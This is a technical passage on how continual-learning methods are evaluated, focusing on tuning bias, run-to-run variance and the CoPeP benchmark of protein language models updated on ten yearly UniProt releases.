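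The web stream also shows that early tuning tends to favour settings that learn fast and do damage later. In the first ten months, Li and colleagues' model had a gap of 0.004 on earlier data with a peak learning rate of 0.00003, and 0.002 with a peak of 0.0001. Over the whole stream, the lower rate gave the smaller gap. The tuning period should therefore cover several changes in the data, and when two settings are nearly tied, the gentler one is safer.

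The bias also affects which methods look useful. In experiments by Mesbahi and colleagues, several techniques for preserving plasticity made badly tuned agents much more stable, although pulling the weights towards their initial values made a simulated walking robot perform worse. Tuning on the whole stream would hide much of this benefit.

### Variation between runs and between test examples

Two runs of the same method usually end with different scores because the random seed changes things like the order of the batches. A score also depends on which examples are in the test set. Researchers have to measure these two kinds of variation separately.

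Measuring variation between seeds requires several training runs. Suppose three runs score 79%, 80% and 81%. The standard deviation is 1 point, and the standard error of the mean is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 80% plus or minus 2.5 points, which is wide because there are so few runs.

Variation between test examples can be estimated from a single model. With accuracy $p$ on $m$ independent examples, the standard error is

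$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The standard error from using a finite test set is 0.4 points for 80% accuracy on 10,000 examples. A larger test set would reduce this error but not the variation between training runs. If a paper reports only the test-set error, a one-point lead might vanish when someone repeats the training. An error bar labeled only "standard error" could refer to either the test-set error or the variation between runs.

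A comparison is more precise when both methods start from the same checkpoint and receive the data in the same order, because some of the random variation then affects both equally.

Repeating runs of large models takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues repeated only one method, ordinary training with monthly cosine decay, and used the variation across its three runs to judge every method. On the 22 general language tasks, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so the half-point lead of 50% replay over no replay could easily be chance. Loss on current web pages hardly varied between the repeated runs, so small differences there are more reliable.

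A fair comparison needs repeated runs, because the results of successive releases within one run are not independent. Each year's model starts from the previous year's weights, so an early lead that arose by chance can last for years. Leading in all ten years of one run is therefore weaker evidence than leading in ten independent runs.

### A score that rewarded ignoring the image

Online accuracy is a common score, measured on the next examples in the stream just before the model trains on them. In 2023, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues showed in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* that models could score well on it while learning almost nothing useful.

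A classifier that ignored the image and repeated the previous label was right 50% of the time on a stream of landmark photos with 10,788 classes. Random guessing would be right 0.01% of the time. On a stream of 39 million photos labelled by location, predicting the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time. Photos close together in the stream often had the same label, probably because people upload several pictures of one place together.

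Neural networks can exploit this pattern too. Hammoud and colleagues trained only the final layer of a pretrained network, using only the most recent images. The network reached 82% online accuracy on the landmarks, over 30 points more than the best existing method they tested. At the end of the stream, its accuracy on data from the whole stream was 5%.

They solved this by testing on images further ahead in the stream, at the shortest distance where the classifier that ignores images does little better than chance. On this test, methods designed to retain old knowledge did best.

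Text has a related problem, because copies of a training page can end up in the test set. Li and colleagues removed these duplicates from their test data and found that the new results correlated strongly with the original ones.

### The choice of trainable layers

Rankings can also depend on how much of the network the developer trains. Iordache and colleagues compared five continual learning methods, including EWC and LwF, on five small image datasets. They trained the last one, two, three, six or all eight blocks of a ResNet and froze the rest. For each dataset, they used 11 task orders and measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's $\tau$:

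$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average $\tau$ ranged from 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) to 0.79 on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Five methods form ten pairs, so changing the number of trainable blocks reversed the order of about two or three pairs on Fashion-MNIST and about one on KMNIST. The rankings differed most between training very few blocks and training all of them.

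Some of these reversals may have other causes. Iordache and colleagues used the same settings for every number of blocks, so a method may have fallen behind because its settings no longer suited it. Some methods also had similar average accuracy, so chance could easily have reversed their order. The size of the effect could be quite different in a pretrained language model, because its frozen layers already contain useful features, while the frozen blocks in this network kept their random starting weights. Still, a developer who plans to update a model with low-rank adapters should compare methods using adapters, since the ranking under full training may not carry over.

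### What makes a stream realistic

Even a well-designed trial can lead to the wrong choice of method if the stream is unrealistic. Releases should arrive in their natural order, since shuffling them removes the trends the model must follow. Most changes should be gradual, because abrupt ones tend to cause more forgetting. Some records should be withdrawn so that unlearning methods have something to remove. The data and the model should be large enough to resemble real pretraining, where a model sees most examples only a few times.

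The rules must also state how much old data each method may use. Replay from a full archive is much easier than replay from 20 images per class. Hammoud and colleagues add that forbidding access to old data does not by itself protect privacy, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the weights.

The table compares the web and protein streams with two popular artificial streams. Split CIFAR-100 gives each task different classes of images, and permuted MNIST scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits differently for each task.

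| | Web pages | Proteins | Split CIFAR-100 | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | By month | By year | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Change between releases | Mostly gradual | Mostly gradual | Entirely new classes | Entirely new pixel order |
| Withdrawals | Not marked | Millions of sequences | None | None |
| Size | 2.9 trillion tokens | 580 million unique entries | 50,000 images | 60,000 images, reused |
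| Access to old data | All earlier months | All earlier years | Usually a small sample | Varies between studies |

Permuted MNIST is useful for studying plasticity because all its tasks are equally difficult, and running hundreds of them with many seeds takes little compute. But scrambling the pixels destroys the shapes that the images have in common, so the network can reuse little of what it learned. The results are therefore a poor guide to how methods perform on releases that share most of their records.

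Split CIFAR-100 can show whether a method reduces severe forgetting, but not how much forgetting to expect on web data, where most subjects come up again month after month. Its scores also depend on whether the model is told which task each image belongs to. In experiments by Lee, Hellan and colleagues, plain replay scored 51% when the model had to choose among all 100 classes and 86% when the choice was limited to the ten classes in the image's task.

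## Testing the methods on ten years of protein data

Patil and colleagues built the CoPeP benchmark from UniProt and used it to test replay, shrink and perturb, hare and tortoise, gradient ascent and random-label learning on the same ten yearly releases. This data stream resembles real updates more closely than artificial image streams do, but the benchmark covers only one small model and one kind of data.

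### The model and the data

A protein language model predicts hidden amino acids from the rest of a sequence, so it has to learn patterns that evolution left in the data. For example, two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together. Biologists use these models to predict which mutations will damage a protein and to design new proteins.

The benchmark uses the 120-million-parameter version of AMPLIFY, which Fournier, Vernon and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Protein Language Models* to question the belief that larger protein models are always better. They argue that scale helps only if protein databases accurately represent which proteins work in nature.

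Each release is a version of UniRef100 from November or December. UniRef100 merges identical sequences, and fragments of at least 11 amino acids, into single entries, according to dkNET's *Resource Summary Report* (2026). Patil and colleagues removed the remaining duplicates, which left 69 million sequences in the 2015 release and 430 million in the 2024 release.

The ten releases have 2.31 billion entries between them but only about 580 million different sequences, so the average sequence appears in four releases. Roughly 150 million of these sequences are missing from the 2024 release. Of the 318 million sequences in the 2022 release, more than 40 million had been withdrawn by 2024.

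The data still change gradually overall. Patil and colleagues compared simple properties such as length and electric charge across the years and found that most had similar distributions. The clearest shift was in the acidity at which a protein has no net charge.

### Why UniProt withdraws sequences

Most withdrawn sequences are surplus copies. *UniProt* (2025), an overview of the database, explains that laboratories often sequence the same organism, or very close relatives, many times. These copies add little information and slow down searches, so UniProt filters out repeated protein sets from the same organism. It also increasingly removes samples from patients, which multiplied during the COVID-19 pandemic.

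UniProt made its largest early removal in March 2015, taking out about 47 million proteins before the first CoPeP release that December. An earlier overview, also titled *UniProt*, reports that the main database had before then reached 90 million sequences, nearly 11 million of them from 4,080 samples of one bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*.

Entries withdrawn from UniProt's main database can remain in UniRef100, which also includes selected records from UniProt's archive. In January 2026, UniProt (2026) counted 203 million entries in the main database and 475 million in UniRef100, so at least 272 million UniRef100 entries must represent archive records alone. UniProt's planned reorganisation, now scheduled for after the first half of 2026, would cut the main database by 43% but may remove far less from a stream like CoPeP. It should also add new species, since UniProt expected the number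 of reference protein sets to rise by 36%.

### Training and persistence-weighted replay

Every model trains for 100,000 steps on each release with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The learning rate decays over the last 10,000 steps, which the next update discards, so by the end of 2024 the continual model has accumulated 910,000 steps. The ten updates take one million steps in total, whereas training a new model every year for the same number of steps as the continual model has accumulated would take 5.05 million. All methods share the same batch size, learning rate and weight decay. A cosine schedule gave about the same result after decay, so the choice of schedule probably did not hurt the models.

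Patil and colleagues' version of replay prefers sequences that have stayed in the database for longer. If $c(x)$ is the number of earlier releases that contain sequence $x$, the chance of drawing it is

$$P(x) = \frac{c(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}|D_i|}$$

This is the same as pooling all the earlier releases, repeats included, and drawing at random. Before the 2024 update, the pool has 1.88 billion entries. A sequence in all nine earlier releases is nine times as likely to be drawn as one that appeared only in 2023.

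Like other replay from old releases, this can bring back withdrawn data. A sequence that UniProt kept for seven years and then removed still has seven entries in the pile, while a good sequence added last year has one. The benchmark's code, Chandar Lab's *CoPeP Public Release*, has an optional filter that keeps only sequences shared by several releases.

The idea came from an experiment without continual learning, in which Patil and colleagues trained new models only on sequences that two releases had in common. For most releases, at least one of these smaller datasets gave a better model than the full release. The best dataset contained the sequences shared by the 2022 and 2024 releases. It had 64% as many sequences as the full 2024 release, and its model had a 2.5% lower perplexity. They repeated the test on one pair of releases with a 350-million-parameter model, and the shared sequences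 again worked better than either full release. How long a sequence has lasted across releases therefore seems to be a useful but rough sign of its value for training.

### Perplexity after the last release

The main test measures perplexity on a separate set of UniProt proteins with experimental evidence that they exist. The table shows the final scores, with the change from sequential training in the last column. The standard errors are about 0.043 for most models, 0.044 for joint training and 0.045 for the new model trained for 100,000 steps.

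| Model | Perplexity | Change from sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence-weighted replay | 6.157 | −4.8% |
| Shrink and perturb | 6.331 | −2.1% |
| New model, 2015 data only, full run | 6.337 | −2.0% |
| Random labels | 6.344 | −1.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.357 | −1.7% |
| Hare and tortoise | 6.381 | −1.3% |
| New model, 2024 data only, matched steps | 6.393 | −1.2% |
| Sequential training | 6.468 | 0 |
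| Joint training on all ten releases | 6.571 | +1.6% |
| New model, 2024 data only, 100,000 steps | 7.478 | +15.6% |

These perplexities are higher than the 5.4 given earlier for AMPLIFY, so it is safest to compare them only with one another.

Starting from last year's weights clearly helps. With only 100,000 training steps on the 2024 data, a new model was 15.6% worse than one that continued from 2023, a gap too large to plausibly come from variation between runs. Replay also clearly beat the other methods, leading shrink and perturb by 0.174. The remaining four methods were within 0.05 of one another, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

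Replay may have performed best because it trained on better data, since a similar benefit appeared in the shared-sequence experiment, where the models had nothing to forget. The benchmark includes only one form of replay, which both repeats old sequences and favours persistent ones. A run that sampled every old sequence with equal probability would separate the two effects.

The test set also over-represents persistent sequences. Patil and colleagues note that it is weighted towards well-studied species whose proteins entered the database early and stayed there. It has many proteins from humans and mice but few from bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms). Replay's lead is still real, but a laboratory interested mainly in newly discovered bacteria should expect less benefit from replay.

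### Why joint training did badly

On the protein data, joint training did worse than every method that trained on the data in sequence, although it is usually hard to beat and did better than sequential training on web text. Patil and colleagues attribute the poor result to the withdrawn data, which the joint model keeps training on to the end.

The numbers make this explanation plausible. If the joint model samples equally from all distinct sequences, about a quarter of its training data are missing from the 2024 release. The scores of the models without special methods also fall in the order the explanation predicts. The new model, which trained only on 2024 data and never saw the withdrawn sequences, scored 6.393. The sequential model, which trained on them for a time, scored 6.468, and the joint model scored 6.571.

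But the model trained only on 2015 data did better than all three, although its data must have included sequences that UniProt later withdrew, so withdrawn data cannot be the whole explanation. The mixture of species may matter too. A growing database can add many strains of the same bacteria, and training a joint model on them does not help it on a test made up mostly of animal proteins. Patil and colleagues did not test this separately.

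### The model that stopped in 2015

The long run on 2015 data is the most awkward result for the benchmark. It used the same number of steps as the continual models but none of the data from the next nine years, and it reached 6.337, which matches every method except replay. Patil and colleagues write that several continual methods outperform it, but shrink and perturb, the second best, beats it by only 0.006.

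They suggest that the 2015 data may be particularly representative of proteins in general, and the shared-sequence experiment somewhat supports this. UniProt's removal of 47 million redundant proteins earlier that year may also have helped, although UniProt kept filtering later releases. The test set is weighted towards proteins discovered early, which would also favour the oldest release.

Repetition makes the result more surprising. The 2015 release is less than a sixth the size of the 2024 release, so a run of the same length repeats each sequence about six times as often. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to fill in hidden amino acids overfit when they repeat UniRef data. If the 2015 run overfit, the harm was too small to put it behind the models trained on newer data.

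Patil and colleagues observe that the continual models generally improve from year to year, and infer that training has not left them unable to learn from later data. A model that keeps training on the 2015 release also improves, which weakens this inference. Some of the yearly improvement must come from extra training steps, and perplexity on this test cannot show how much the new sequences contributed. A test set of proteins discovered after 2015 would measure this better, especially if it included species that the older data barely cover.

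### What the error bars cover

Patil and colleagues label the uncertainty as a standard error. Its values are almost identical for ten models trained in very different ways, which suggests that it measures variation between test proteins, since variation between repeated runs would probably differ more from method to method. The example in Chandar Lab's code also stores each checkpoint under a method and a release, without a random seed. Both observations suggest that each method was run only once.

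The error bars are probably too wide for judging differences between these particular models. Every model is tested on the same proteins, and a protein that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. The standard error of the difference between two models would be 0.061 if their errors were independent, but only 0.014 if their errors had a correlation of 0.95. Chandar Lab has released checkpoints and results, so other researchers could test the models protein by protein without retraining them.

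Variation between seeds matters most when comparing methods, but the error bars don't include it. All five improvements over sequential training also depend on the same sequential run. If that run ended 0.1 too high by chance, four unrelated methods would appear to help by similar amounts, which is close to what the table shows. The methods may instead all help a little. Running sequential training two or three more times would take the least compute of any way to find out, and the result would affect every comparison in the table.

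### How the search chose the settings

Patil and colleagues tuned each method separately. They first tried eight random settings for 50,000 steps each, then used the results to choose eight more. They continued training with the best four of the 16 settings for another 150,000 steps and kept the one that performed best at 200,000 steps.

The search over settings was thorough for methods that nobody had used at this scale. Each of the five methods got 16 attempts, while sequential training, the baseline, had no settings of its own and kept the shared learning rate. On web text, the peak learning rate strongly affected sequential training, so tuning it here might have improved the baseline.

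The search ranked settings by validation loss, apparently on the same proteins used to compute the reported perplexities. This biases the comparison in favour of the five tuned methods, though probably only slightly, since there were only one or two settings per method. The study's other benchmarks, ProteinGym, PEER and DGEB, do not have this problem.

The trials were also too short to detect damage that builds up over nine updates, since the longest covered only about two years of the stream at 100,000 steps per release. Even so, the 16 trials took 1.4 million steps for each method, more than the ten updates themselves. This may be acceptable to a laboratory that can reuse the settings for years, but one that has to search again after every change in the data could use the same compute for longer training.

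The methods may also use different amounts of compute for the same number of steps. Gradient ascent and random-label learning process a second batch from the forget set at every step. If that batch is as large as the first, each step takes about twice as much compute.

### What the selected settings do

| Method | Setting | Range searched | Selected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Share of the loss on old data | 0 to 1 | 0.357 |
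| Shrink and perturb | Share of each old weight kept | 0 to 0.9 | 0.310 |
| Shrink and perturb | Scale of the noise | 0 to 1 | 0.713 |
| Hare and tortoise | Momentum | 0.5 to 1 | 0.931 |
| Hare and tortoise | Steps between resets | 10 to 10,000 | 559 |
| Gradient ascent | Weight of the forget loss | 0 to 1 | 0.0151 |
| Random labels | Weight of the forget loss | 0 to 1 | 0.0018 |

The replay share of 36% understates how much old data the model sees, because at least 64% of the 2024 release was already in earlier releases. If the current batches come from the whole release, at least about 77% of the loss in the last update is on sequences from previous years.

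The shrink and perturb settings were harsh. Each reset keeps 31% of each weight and adds noise at 71% of the scale of the initial weights, whereas Ash and Adams used noise at 1% or less in their experiments. Noise would make up 37% of the variance after a reset if trained weights were typically three times as large as the initial ones, and 84% if they were the same size. Nine resets would leave less than 0.003% of the 2015 weights if training restored nothing in between.

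Yet the final model was better than the sequential one and far better than a new model after 100,000 steps. Training must have rebuilt what each reset disturbed, and enough structure must have survived to give the model an advantage over a new one. Access to the current release surely helped, since it still contains most of the old sequences. The result is therefore little evidence of how such a reset would work on a stream with less overlap. The search also excluded mild shrinking, since every setting kept at most 90% of a weight.

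With these settings, hare and tortoise acts as short-term smoothing. The tortoise lags the hare by only about 14 steps, so each reset undoes 2.4% of steady progress. Averaging reduces independent fluctuations in the weights to about 19% of their size. A few hundred steps into a new release, the tortoise contains practically no direct contribution from the previous release and so cannot store old knowledge. Any benefit must come from less noise or from the restart itself.

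A slow average might still work on proteins. The search drew momentum values evenly between 0.5 and 1, so each random draw had a 2% chance of exceeding 0.99, and the chance that at least one of the first eight did was about 15%. The search may never have tried a value near the 0.999 that Lee and colleagues used on images, and short trials would probably have put such a value at a disadvantage anyway.

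The two unlearning weights are close to zero, although the search allowed values up to 1. In each step, a withdrawn amino acid counts 1/66 as much as a current one under gradient ascent, and far less under random labels. But each withdrawn sequence comes up more often than each current one, because there are fewer of them. If a release has 430 million sequences and 20 million have just been withdrawn, each withdrawn sequence has about a third of the influence of a current one under gradient ascent, and about 4% under random labels. Under gradient ascent, several withdrawn near copies of a retained protein could together outweigh it.

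Searching for low validation loss doesn't favour thorough unlearning, because a model can predict good proteins well whether or not it still recognizes withdrawn ones. Neither perplexity nor the other benchmarks measure the loss on the forget set or how quickly a copy of the model relearns it. The scores therefore show that a small amount of unlearning did not hurt perplexity and may have improved it, but they don't show that the model forgot anything. It is also hard to see how random labels with such a small weight could lower perplexity by 1.9%. A small, steady effect can add up over 90,000 steps, but an unlucky sequential run is at least as plausible an explanation.

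### Ranking mutations with ProteinGym

ProteinGym tests whether a model can predict the effects of mutations that laboratories have measured. The model never trains on the measurements. It gives each mutated protein a probability, and researchers compare the order of these probabilities with the order of the laboratory results. They measure agreement with Spearman correlation, which for $n$ mutations without ties is

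$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of mutation $i$. If a model swaps the first and second of five mutations and also the third and fourth, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

Gradient ascent and hare and tortoise did best on this test. Random-label learning and shrink and perturb also beat sequential training, which beat joint training. Replay had clearly the best perplexity but came last of the six continual methods on this test.

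A model can predict natural proteins too confidently to rank their mutations. Suppose it gives the natural amino acid at some position a probability of 0.60, a harmless substitute 0.30 and a damaging one 0.01. The substitutes' log-probabilities are 0.7 and 4.1 below the natural amino acid's, so the model ranks them correctly. If it instead gives the natural amino acid 0.9981 and every alternative 0.0001, both substitutes are 9.2 below, and the model can't rank one above the other. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (2025) reports that predictions are best for most proteins when the model gives the natural sequence a moderate probability.

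Replay could push the model past this range by repeating well-studied proteins, and gradient ascent could hold it back by lowering the probability of related proteins that have been withdrawn. Nobody has checked either effect in the CoPeP models.

Patil and colleagues offer a different explanation, that replay favours historical sequences while ProteinGym depends on sensitivity to particular mutations. They also did not remove ProteinGym's natural proteins from the training data, so a model that memorizes those proteins or their neighbours may have an advantage. This second point fits the results poorly. Memorization should have helped replay too, since laboratories tend to measure mutations in proteins they have known for a long time.

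Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) give a reason for caution about small differences on this test. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, they tested 14 AMPLIFY models on 213 sets of ProteinGym measurements. Each model had been trained from scratch on one yearly release between 2011 and 2024, with a single seed. The average correlation did not rise steadily with more data. It fell between 2018 and 2021, and peaked at 0.38.

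Patil and colleagues got their best single-year model from 2021, but in Spinner and colleagues' results that year came at the end of a decline. The two groups trained their models for different numbers of steps, which may explain some of the disagreement. Chance could also explain some of it, because each group did only one run per year.

The average also hides differences between proteins. Spinner and colleagues found that predictions tended to improve with later releases for proteins with many known relatives, but improved less or got worse for those with few. For one well-studied bacterial enzyme, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the years. A laboratory that works on a particular protein family should therefore measure the benefit of updates on that family.

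A small amount of laboratory data can matter more than the choice of release. When Spinner and colleagues trained a simple regression on 10% of the measurements for each protein, the average correlation rose to 0.52. They split the data randomly, so mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the task easier. The gain over the best model without measurements is still large.

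### Fine-tuning on other tasks

The two remaining benchmarks test whether a model's internal representations are useful for other tasks. PEER covers general protein tasks, while DGEB focuses on more diverse and less studied proteins. The tasks use different units, so Patil and colleagues calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model beats the other checkpoints.

| Test | Best | Also notable |
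|---|---|---|
| UniProt perplexity | Replay | Joint training is worse than every continual method |
| ProteinGym | Gradient ascent; hare and tortoise | Replay is the worst continual method |
| PEER | Shrink and perturb | Replay and a new model with matched steps share second place |
| DGEB | Random labels | Sequential training does poorly |

A win rate does not measure the size of each win. A model that beats another by 0.1 points on three tasks and loses by ten points on a fourth has a 75% win rate. Patil and colleagues also compare the best checkpoint of each method, which may come from any year. This shows each method's peak performance, but a laboratory that trains on new data as it arrives has to use the model it has that year.

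Longer training helped little on these two benchmarks. New models trained for only 100,000 steps did about as well as most of the continually trained ones, despite much higher perplexity. A laboratory that needs a model only for tasks like these might not need the long training or the search for settings.

Patil and colleagues suggest that shrink and perturb did well on PEER because it encourages broad generalization, and that random labels did well on DGEB because they discourage overfitting to well-studied sequences. The first explanation agrees with the image experiments. The second is less convincing, since random labels apply only to withdrawn sequences, and well-studied sequences are the least likely to be withdrawn. The DGEB result needs repeating before anyone chooses random labels because of it, since the weight was so small and the result apparently comes from a single run.

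Gradient ascent was the only method that clearly failed. Its win rates on both PEER and DGEB dropped sharply after the 2022 release. A map of its internal representations also had an unusual rope-like shape, while the maps for most other methods kept a similar overall structure. Patil and colleagues suggest that one of the larger removals of sequences, which came in 2022, may have disrupted the training.

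A larger forget set does not by itself strengthen gradient ascent in this setup, because every step uses one forget batch with the same weight. If the removal caused the drop, the kind of sequences removed probably mattered more than their number. They may have had more relatives among the retained proteins, or covered more families, so that ascent damaged features the model still needed. Damage from earlier updates may also have built up until it affected the scores. Comparing the loss on retained relatives before and after the 2022 update could help distinguish these possibilities.

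The problem does not show in the final perplexity of 6.357, so a developer who uses gradient ascent on such a stream should test the model on its intended tasks after each large removal and keep the previous checkpoint until the updated model passes.
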